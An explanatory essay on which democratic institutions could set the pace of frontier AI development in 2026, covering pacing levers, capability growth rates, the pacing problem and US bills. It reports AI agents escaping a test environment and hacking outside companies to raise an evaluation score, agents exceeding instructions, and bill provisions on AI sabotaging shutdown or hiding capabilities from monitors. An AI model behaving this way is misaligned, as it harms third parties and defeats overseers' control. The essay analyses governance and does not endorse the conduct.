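# Which Democratic Institutions Could Realistically Set the Speed of Frontier AI Development

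## What would it mean for a democratic institution to set the speed of AI?

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. In late 2026 only a few companies build such models, with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in front and Chinese developers some months behind. The pace of AI development is how soon developers build models above a given level of capability. It differs from how soon they release those models and how widely people use them. Pacing means deliberately changing that pace through a rule, an order or an agreement.

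During 2026, the heads of leading AI companies, more than a thousand of their employees, and members of several legislatures called for some public role in setting the pace of AI development. Those calls leave open which public institution could make that decision, and whether it could do so in time to matter.

### Where the speed can change

A company developing a new frontier model first trains many small models to learn which data and methods work. It then commits a great deal of compute (the computing power used to train, test or run models) to pretraining, the long first stage in which the model learns to predict text. Next comes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, such as writing a program that must pass a test, and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. Staff test the result for useful and dangerous abilities, use it inside the company, and eventually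 release it to customers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides the same path into research, internal deployment and external deployment.

Internal deployment matters a good deal for pace because a model can help build its successor before any customer has seen it. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote that AI was already accelerating parts of the research behind the next generation of models, but that fully autonomous recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems drive one generation after another by themselves, was not yet happening. A rule that covered only public release would not limit the use of unreleased models in this research.

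A company or a government can change the speed with four main levers:

- A training pause stops or postpones particular training runs.
- A compute limit caps the computing power that a developer may put into one training run, or into AI research as a whole.
- A waiting period fixes a delay before a developer may release a new model or use it to build the next one.
- Release approval obliges a developer to get permission before customers can use a model.

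Advocates of pacing disagree about which method to use. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, prefers caps on the compute that companies use for AI research to rules that block a model when its capabilities outrun its safeguards (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland argues that one problem with blocking is that the science of risk assessment is too immature for officials to avoid contested judgement calls. A compute cap is easier for officials to enforce, but it limits what a given model can do less directly.

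### Who sets the speed now

AI companies mostly set the speed themselves. Lehane conceded that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" for managing the gravest risks. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decision. No public body is responsible for any of these steps. The US government has intervened in releases. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration had spent two months restricting frontier systems and selectively clearing them, with few rules. But Trump rejected slowing development itself, telling reporters in September that the US would not be "putting on brakes", as Condon (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*.

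The companies have sometimes slowed down on their own. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents were trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports that the company first stopped running frontier models in research jobs that could execute code or reach the internet through tools. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to deploy. The largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at that date, but smaller training runs and evaluations continued.

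A second halt came in late September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that agents searching federal government websites had gone beyond their instructions. OpenAI told reporters it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards, and Condon noted that the company expected to have to "hit pause" again. By 23 October, OpenAI had published *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which describes the offline environments and adversarial tests the company used to strengthen containment as it resumed frontier training.

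Anthropic slowed down without an incident prompting it. In September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on risk can keep up. His follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), calls a full stop "infeasible and undesirable" and lists voluntary steps alongside an outline of legislation. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces the main passage. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment (how reliably the model behaves as its developers intend). As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model for research into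 making future models more capable.

Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay of a pretraining run very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland looked at how much it would delay the arrival of dangerous capabilities. The AI Futures Project's model gave a median of two to three days, which Lifland thought was a slight underestimate. Presumably the effect is much shorter than six weeks because Anthropic postponed one run but kept its research going, so the later run can start from better methods. In the same model, the 14-day wait has a larger effect if companies keep it up throughout the period of rapid acceleration. It would then delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

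These figures come from a group that wants AI research paused as soon as possible, and they depend on a model of a process nobody has observed. Even so, they would have to be very wrong for the true figure to be months rather than days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared the offer to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post was more favourable, pointing out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety, which a count of days does not include.

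Competition explains much of this modesty. Axios described the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by continuing, whatever the others do, even though all might prefer that everyone slow down. A company that stops alone falls behind its rivals and gives the world little extra time.

### The calls for a public decision

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter from employees of frontier AI companies, starts from that problem. It has been signed by 1,386 employees, up from 1,134 at its launch on 28 July, including Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. They wrote that companies may be close to automating AI research, that capabilities could then outrun human understanding and control, and that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They ask only that the US government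 back an international effort to create the technical and governmental tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

The signatories asked for the means to slow down later, but did not say whether anyone should slow down now or who should decide to use those means. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, by thezvi, includes a comment from one of the signatories, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who wanted democratic processes to settle the pace and argued that this is impossible while the public and policymakers lack the necessary information. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, but it does not represent the whole workforce. Andrew Trask's count on the first evening, also reproduced by thezvi, put the signatories at about 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's.

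Critics responded immediately, and The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* grouped their complaints. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American laboratories held back. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, said of the companies that "they could just stop". Others suspected established firms of wanting rules that keep newcomers out. Sinofsky's point has some force, since OpenAI did stop twice, but those pauses lasted weeks and bound only one firm. By contrast, thezvi quoted Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, as complaining that the wording was too soft about what could go wrong.

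OpenAI had gone further on the question of who decides. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal law dated 2 June, says that no "one lab, company, or special interest group" should decide the pace of AI innovation, and that societies should make the choice through democratic processes. The detailed proposals are more cautious. OpenAI wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the US Commerce Department that evaluates AI models, to examine the most capable models before release. CAISI would recommend safeguards but could not approve or block anything, and a developer could go ahead without penalty if CAISI missed its deadline. The government would learn more about the speed of AI, but companies would still choose it. By September Lehane was asking for shared standards on when development should slow or stop, again without naming a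 body that could order a slowdown or halt.

An older appeal gives the public a much larger role. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental work. More than 50,000 people signed it, according to the AI Safety Newsletter. Under the statement, the ban would lift only with both broad scientific agreement that developers can build superintelligence safely and controllably and strong public support. Without that support, the ban would remain even if all scientists were satisfied.

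### Should the public decide at all?

The basic argument for democratic control is that people exposed to a risk should have a say in it. Political philosophers call a general version of this the all-affected interests principle: everyone whose interests a decision affects should be able to take part in it as an equal. The principle is unusually easy to apply to frontier AI because even people who refuse to buy a chatbot are exposed to AI systems that break into other people's computers. More than a thousand insiders have also now signed a statement that companies could lose control of what they build.

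The principle does not favour going slowly. Amodei wrote in the September essay that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and patients who need those cures have as strong an interest in the pace as anyone who fears an accident. How much danger to accept for how much benefit, and on whose behalf, is partly a question of values, over which engineers have no special authority.

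A common objection is that voters know too little. Frontier AI is hard to follow even for specialists, and companies hold most of the evidence. An essay published by Publix, a Berlin centre for journalism, addresses the related claim that firms may decide alone because only they have the knowledge, money and speed to win an arms race against undemocratic rivals. The essay argues that democratic legitimacy depends on actual control by the public, which a safe product does not provide. That is right, but it doesn't address voters' lack of knowledge. A better reply may be that voters seldom master the engineering of anything they govern. They choose representatives, who set aims and hire people to do the measuring. This fails when officials cannot see what they are supposed to judge, and OpenAI's own blueprint says that policymakers have limited visibility into progress towards recursive self-improvement.

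In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich (2022) opposes the demand that more people take part more directly in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment. He argues that such participation meets no real need for legitimation, duplicates existing governing structures, and uses up time and money. He would instead make the administrative and executive parts of existing government more democratic. His objection is therefore to new layers of participation rather than to parliaments and regulators. It applies most strongly to a citizens' panel that would duplicate an agency, and hardly at all to a statute.

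Noorman and Swierstra argue in *Democratizing AI from a Sociotechnical Perspective* (2023) that relying on outside political control underestimates how much AI already influences democratic processes. If AI shapes what citizens read and how they argue, existing institutions cannot govern it from a neutral position. This is a reason to worry about the quality of any public decision on pace, but not much of a reason to leave the decision to the companies, whose products are the source of the influence.

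Some argue that ordinary law already gives democratic institutions enough say over the speed of AI. A liberal democracy passes general laws and lets people act freely within them, rather than voting on each new product. Masley makes a similar argument in *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?* against the increasingly popular complaint that AI is not happening "in a democratic way", while also worrying that AI could concentrate power. Companies do have to obey laws, including recent statutes on frontier AI in California, New York and Illinois. OpenAI wants Congress to build on those three, and the duties it lists for a federal law cover risk evaluation, audits, incident reports, security and whistleblower protection, but not how fast a company may go. If existing law settles the speed of AI, it does so by leaving it unregulated, and a legislature is entitled to decide otherwise.

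It is harder to account for people abroad. "The society that lives under AI is the global society", Himmelreich wrote, and the US Congress is accountable to about 4 per cent of the world's population. Taken literally, the all-affected interests principle would give everyone on earth a vote, which no institution can deliver. Some philosophers prefer a narrower rule, that the people bound by a law should have a say in it. Under that rule Congress may regulate American companies, but a person in Lagos or Jakarta who bears the same risk gets no say. An international body could include more countries, but giving a government a seat does not necessarily give its citizens a say. The objection applies to every national institution, and just as much to a company board in San Francisco.

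None of this supports the companies' claim to decide alone, but it is a reason to look past the word "democratic", which a company can easily use. In *What's Democratic About 'Democratizing AI'?*, Acosta-Navas, Kugelberg and colleagues argue that technology companies invoke the language of democracy without considering how to ensure collective governance. OpenAI's blueprint is open to a similar criticism because it endorses democratic decisions about pace but gives no public body the power to make them.

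### Four tests, and two kinds of decision

Whether a particular institution could do the job depends on four things.

Decision time is the time from the first formal proposal to a decision that imposes a binding duty on developers. A speech, a report or a set of recommendations does not count as such a decision.

Technical capacity means the staff, access and tools an institution needs to judge what a model can do and what a limit would achieve. AI companies now hold much of this capacity. OpenAI concluded on 7 August 2026 that its model Astra might have critical hacking abilities, and it released its public statement on pacing eleven days later. One remedy is the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a company with access like an employee's. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators voluntarily.

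A decision is legitimate when people have reasons to accept it even if they dislike it. Those reasons can include who took part, how the institution reached the decision, and how well the decision works. An expert agency may do well on results and badly on participation, and a referendum could easily do the reverse.

Reach is the share of frontier developers that a decision can bind. Anthropic's 14-day wait reaches one company. A US statute would reach every American developer but, at least directly, none in China. Amodei estimates that the best Chinese models are rarely more than six to twelve months behind.

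An institution does not have to pass every test for every decision, because controlling the pace of AI involves two kinds of decision. An authorising decision, usually a statute or a treaty, gives an institution power over pace. An operating decision later uses that power, for example to order a pause or change a limit. Central banking works this way in many countries. A legislature sets the bank's mandate once, and a committee then changes interest rates several times a year without seeking the legislature's approval again.

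OpenAI's internal rules have the same structure on a smaller scale. Management decided in advance what should happen when monitoring software flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary. Safety, security and research staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot. Management's earlier, slower decision allows staff to decide quickly and gives them the authority to do so.

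Public institutions can divide the work of setting AI's speed in several ways. A legislature might write a fixed number into law, such as the length of a waiting period, and leave officials nothing to decide. It might give an agency wide discretion, which saves time later but moves the decision further from voters. Or it might write a trigger, a condition that starts or lifts a restriction once someone establishes that it has been met. The superintelligence statement sets two conditions for ending its ban, scientific agreement and public support, but doesn't name anyone with the authority to declare that either has been met.

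## How quickly would an institution have to decide?

A decision on the speed of AI development comes too late if developers have already moved far beyond the models that legislators or officials had in mind. How soon that happens depends on how fast AI capabilities change, and the available measures give rather different rates.

### How fast capabilities change

The best-known measure comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt more than a hundred software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the time the professionals took. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the agent a 50 per cent chance of success. A two-hour horizon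 therefore indicates how hard a task the agent can manage, not how long it can work alone.

In January, METR (2026) estimated the doubling time of this horizon at 130.8 days, or about 4.3 months, for models released since 2023. For the whole series, which starts in 2019, the estimate was 196.5 days.

The tasks are tidier than most work because they are self-contained and a computer can score nearly all of them. The human times come from people new to the problem. METR also warned in May that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few long tasks. Cotra (2026) gave an example in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and the estimated horizon rose from about 5 hours to about 12. But the 95 per cent confidence interval for the newer model ran from 5.3 hours to 66, so the real change could be anything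 from almost no progress to a thirteenfold increase.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated METR's measurements in November with a new set of tasks, including much longer ones and some that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

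OpenAI and Google have published figures closer to everyday research, based on how AI performs in their own work. These figures depend on which tasks staff think are worth giving to AI, which presumably changes as the models improve.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used company data of this kind to dispute forecasts built on METR's horizons. At 80 per cent success, the task lengths extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times those OpenAI found internally and 41 times those Google found. OpenAI's internal figure also grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. Naam discusses the objection that some in-house tasks may be impossible, which would hold down the success rate however good the model. Still, the gap is too large to ignore, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found something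 similar on a small scale at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. None of the six models tested on Epoch's own work met the standard it expects of an employee.

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, rather than how well it performs tasks. It is measured before any reinforcement learning, and lower is better. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, released the company's record of pretraining loss in November and proposed loss as a shared basis for pacing AI development. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analysed the 13 OpenAI models in that record, all tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

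That change of speed may not last. gw (2026) argued in *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then collected two years of research gains at once. If so, the steep stretch partly reflects delayed gains. The flat stretch before it also hid progress. Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training, so an official who watched only loss would have missed most of it.

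In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published the company's own loss curve in December and called loss an excellent research tool, but with drawbacks as the basis for a limit. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) summarised two of Anthropic's worries about a pretraining limit: companies would try to get more out of reinforcement learning, and they could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

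The time between leading models is the crudest measure, though perhaps the easiest for a legislator to picture. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports scores on Epoch's capabilities index of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. By November, newer versions of Astra and Fable led the index. An agency that took three months to examine a model could easily finish after the model's successor was on sale. Release dates also leave out models that companies keep internal, and OpenAI's loss record includes one that is ahead of anything it has released.

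The growth rate may be rising. METR spent part of the autumn inside Anthropic studying how far AI speeds up the company's research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the central estimate, which is that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. A parliament trying to work out how much time it had could not check this properly, and nor could any other outsider, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

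### What a delay costs

If a measure doubles every *d* months and an institution needs *L* months to reach a binding decision, the measure grows by a factor of 2^(L/d) in that time. The table below applies this formula to three decision times, first with a round doubling time of four months and then with METR's two estimates. Two of the decision times are illustrative, 24 months for a statute and three months for a ruling. The third, 18 days, is how long the US government's suspension of Anthropic's models lasted in 2026.

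| Decision time | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 130.8 days (since 2023) | Doubling every 196.5 days (since 2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months (statute) | 64-fold | 48-fold | 13-fold |
| 3 months (regulator's ruling) | 1.7-fold | 1.6-fold | 1.4-fold |
| 18 days (emergency order) | 1.1-fold | 1.1-fold | 1.1-fold |

A 48-fold increase from Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon would be 576 hours, or more than three months of full-time human work. Legislators who began drafting a law with 12-hour models in mind would end up regulating models with a 576-hour horizon.

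The longer an institution takes to decide, the harder it is to predict how much AI capabilities will grow in the meantime. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times, and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every variation. An error of that size matters little for an 18-day order, but over 24 months, a 10 per cent error in either direction means the time horizon could grow anywhere from about 34-fold to 74-fold. A law that fixes a capability limit two years ahead would depend on an estimate this uncertain, which is one argument for rules that adjust automatically.

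None of these factors measures danger. METR's horizon tracks success at tidy software tasks, and even there the same multiple doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Danger also depends on safeguards and on who can use the model.

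Some dangers arrive in steps, which is a problem even for a fast institution. A model poses no risk of escaping a locked test environment until a slight improvement lets it break out. A 1.1-fold change in task length could include such a step, while a 48-fold change might include several or none. The calculation is best read as a measure of how out of date the evidence behind a decision has become.

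Gathering the evidence also takes time. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a single model's time horizon, partly because its staff must check whether the model cheated. An agency that started with no evidence and had 18 days to decide would spend most of that time waiting for this measurement.

### Does the law always arrive late?

Legal scholars call the general difficulty the pacing problem. Gary Marchant, Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert devoted a book to it, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011). According to Marchant, the problem has two parts: laws go out of date because they assume a fairly static technology, and the legislatures, agencies and courts that should update them have become slower.

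Deciding faster would not be enough, and David Collingridge explained why in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, society could easily change its course but does not know which harms to prevent. By the time the harms are plain, industries and habits have grown up around the technology, and change has become "expensive, difficult and time consuming". This is now known as the Collingridge dilemma. Collingridge wanted governments to prefer decisions they could later recognise as mistaken and easily reverse, which for AI would favour a pause with an end date over a permanent cap.

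Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) applied both ideas to AI. He compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello. He wrote that in the several years Congress spends on a law, AI could go from a plaything to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He accepted that legislation is often slow for good reasons, since governments hold grave powers.

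His account of Anthropic's own lobbying illustrates Collingridge's dilemma fairly well. In 2023 and 2024, he wrote, the company could see that serious risks were likely but not what form they would take, and early rules might have imposed pointless duties while missing the real dangers. So it backed transparency laws first. By June 2026 he thought the risks were clear enough to justify binding tests and a government power to block releases, and he worried that even policymakers' early moves were at least a year behind the technology.

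Some scholars reject the idea of a "law lag", in which law trails behind technology. Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and law, argues in *The Ethics of Invention* (2016) that societies shape technologies from the start, through what they fund, permit, own and make people liable for. Meg Leta Jones's *Does Technology Drive Law?* (2018) similarly argues against treating technology as the driver of law. On this view, the idea of a law lag is misleading because it treats the speed of invention as a fact of nature that governments can only react to.

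Some evidence from AI supports them. Export controls already affect who can buy advanced chips, and Anthropic's postponed training run showed that the speed is partly a matter of choice. It suits a company to describe exponential progress as something that happens to it as well as to everyone else. But Jasanoff's argument establishes that states influence the general direction of a technology, and a government that has shaped the chip market for years may still be unable to respond to a particular model within a fortnight. The numbers in the table still apply to responses to individual models.

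In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that adopting AI takes much longer than inventing its methods or building useful products from them. Factories took about four decades to get the full benefit of electricity because owners had to redesign buildings and working practices around it. If AI spreads in the same way, most of its effects on jobs and public services will take decades, and a statute that takes two years to pass would not be especially late.

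The evidence from Naam and from Epoch's tests fits this view quite well. The view is less useful for the dangers that prompted the calls for pacing, because these don't depend on wide adoption. The OpenAI agents that broke into outside companies in July did so from a test environment, before any customer was involved. A company that uses a new model to build the next one doesn't have to wait for anyone else to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that research is full of the open-ended work at which models are still weak, and METR's failed evaluation designs support them. METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests the opposite. This disagreement greatly affects how long an institution has to decide. Someone chiefly worried about jobs can give a legislature years, while someone worried about automated AI research probably can't.

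### How long rivals would allow

Foreign competition also limits how long a national slowdown can last. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, written shortly after the employees' letter, puts the American lead over China in raw capability at about four to eight months. The group estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the US halted.

The halt would last longer than the lead because, in the group's view, much of China's progress comes from American work. Chinese companies train models on the outputs of stronger American ones (distillation) and use algorithms that American researchers discovered. Both sources would run out if American companies stopped. The estimate also assumes that China would continue at full speed.

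Amodei's estimate of six to twelve months is less precise and somewhat higher. The bigger uncertainty is how much Chinese developers depend on distillation. If they depend on it less than the AI Futures Project believes, they would continue at close to their present speed, and the group's own figure for the lead implies that they would catch up in four to eight months. Theft could shorten the period further, because American companies cannot yet keep out a determined foreign state. The group sees this as a reason to slow down, since a country that pauses while it improves security might end up with a larger lead than one that races ahead and has its best models stolen.

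If the American lead is six months to a year, how quickly a slowdown can be ended matters more than how quickly it can begin. Companies keep working while Congress debates a halt, so the debate doesn't use up the lead, but the halt does. If ending the halt required another statute that took 24 months to pass, China would catch up long before American companies could restart. A national halt therefore needs an expiry date in the original law, or an official with the power to lift it within weeks.

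As an illustration, the AI Futures Project also suggests that the most dangerous period might last 18 months at full speed, from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all mental work. Its members expect the first milestone between 2027 and 2030, with substantial uncertainty. If the 18-month figure is roughly right, a legislature that waited for the first milestone and then took 24 months to pass a law would finish about six months after the second.

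## Can legislatures set the speed?

A president can order an agency to test AI models, but the next president can cancel the order. A statute lasts until another statute replaces it. Legislatures also control public money, create the penalties that courts impose, and can bind the executive. In 1992, for example, Congress used a spending law to limit nuclear tests. Nuala O'Connor, a specialist in technology governance, told Newsweek in *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) that it is uncertain whether US law has any mechanism for an industry-wide slowdown. Congress could remove that uncertainty by creating one.

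By early December 2026 it had not done so, although its members had proposed a good deal.

### What Congress proposed in 2026

On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to support a federal law overriding state AI laws. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had persuaded her to take part.

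Under the proposal described in a *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Trahan, developers with revenue above $500 million would have to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and hire a licensed private auditor, or face fines of up to $1 million a day. The Commerce Department's CAISI would receive $100 million a year for three years and could pay technical experts more than ordinary civil servants earn. If an auditor found a model too dangerous to release, an attorney general could ask a court to block it, as the Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* pointed out, but no official could slow training.

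In exchange, states would lose the power to regulate the development of AI models for three years, though they could still regulate how people use them. In July 2025 the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Brad Carson, a former congressman who runs the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the new override a "generational mistake", Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The conservative Republican Chip Roy called it a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The override was the most important part of the draft for the pace of development, because it would have taken the power to slow development away from the states without giving it to anyone in Washington.

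Seven weeks later, on 23 July, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill would require a company to keep a working means of shutting down any AI system that it offers to others, if developing the system used more than $100 million of compute at current cloud prices and the system earned the company at least $500 million in the previous year.

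The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown, or something milder, after finding that a "covered incident" had occurred. Four kinds of event count:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and at least 10 people die or the damage reaches $100 million.
- It hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
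- Its developer or operator loses control of it.

A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. Defying an order could cost $20 million a day.

Only the second kind of event requires harm, so the bill could stop a model before it hurt anyone. The fourth kind is very broad. It includes a system that pursues an unintended goal by changing its safety restrictions without permission. Read literally, this might cover a coding agent that switches off a restriction to finish its task.

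In other places the bill is narrow. It is a way to stop a released model after something has gone wrong. Its sponsors presented it as a response to the escape of OpenAI's agents that month, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). But its definition of an incident excludes "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agents were taking a cybersecurity test when they broke out. A court might hold that they had left the test by the time they reached Hugging Face, since the bill defines red-teaming as something done in a controlled environment. An unreleased model also earns no revenue, so it probably falls outside the bill until customers can use it. The Secretary could widen the definitions of covered companies and systems by rule, but not the definition of an incident.

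Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a shorter successor to their draft, on the same day. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on LessWrong, noted that the new version cut the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours. The bill also added an emergency power, which matters more for pace. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a company's development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and could continue only with a new finding by the Secretary.

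This power does reach training, but the Secretary would have to show that a particular model posed a present or impending risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Concern that the whole industry was moving too fast would not meet that test. The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal body to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, so it would limit the executive as well as the companies.

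The arrangements for carrying it out were weak too. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, another LessWrong post, criticised how little the bill did to establish the office that would write the rules and license auditors. The bill also covered only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold that officials could raise but not lower. If better methods produced equally dangerous models with less compute, the law would not cover them until Congress amended it.

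By December the proposals had become stronger. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared the three leading bills and found that none would override stronger state laws. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would let the government block dangerous models but set no binding federal safety standards, and Obernolte had not formally joined it. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company could release an advanced model (Targeted News Service, 3 December).

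The SAFE AI Act goes furthest of the three. Its draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block releases. It would also let CAISI impose "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to model development, which presumably include compute. Hashim and colleagues concluded that CAISI could in effect use the bill to ban fully automated AI research. It is the only one of the three that would give a public body continuing control over the pace of development, and the only one with sponsors from both parties.

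But apart from the emergency powers, most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect until 18 months after enactment. At the rate METR estimated for models released since 2023, the length of software tasks AI can manage would grow about 18-fold in that time. At METR's slower long-run rate, it would grow about sevenfold.

In September, Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). After the November elections, he also called for a pause on advanced AI. The ban would stop training at some point, but companies could develop AI as fast as they liked up to that point, and someone would have to define it.

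| Proposal | Stage by early December 2026 | Strongest power over a model | What it could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Draft, June | A court may block deployment | Release |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced, July | Shutdown order after an incident | Use of a released model |
| FRONTIER Act, first version | Introduced, July | Suspension for 45 or 90 days | Training, internal use or release, in an emergency |
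| Sanders bill | Unveiled, September | Permanent ban on superintelligence | Training above a ceiling |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Published | Government may block dangerous models | Mainly release |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced, December | Approval before release | Release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Limits on growth in capabilities or on inputs | Training, continuously |

### After the November elections

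Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) reports that more than half of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. That is a weaker mandate for slowing AI than it may appear, because voters angry about a data centre's effect on electricity bills would have given the same answer as those afraid of losing control of AI.

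The new majority's power to pass laws is also limited. Unpassed bills lapse when the old Congress ends on 3 January, so their sponsors must introduce them again. Democrats could hold as many as 56 Senate seats, according to a letter from the office of Sen. Hickenlooper (2026), but ending debate on most bills takes 60 votes. Trump still opposed regulation in mid-September, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), and overriding a presidential veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house.

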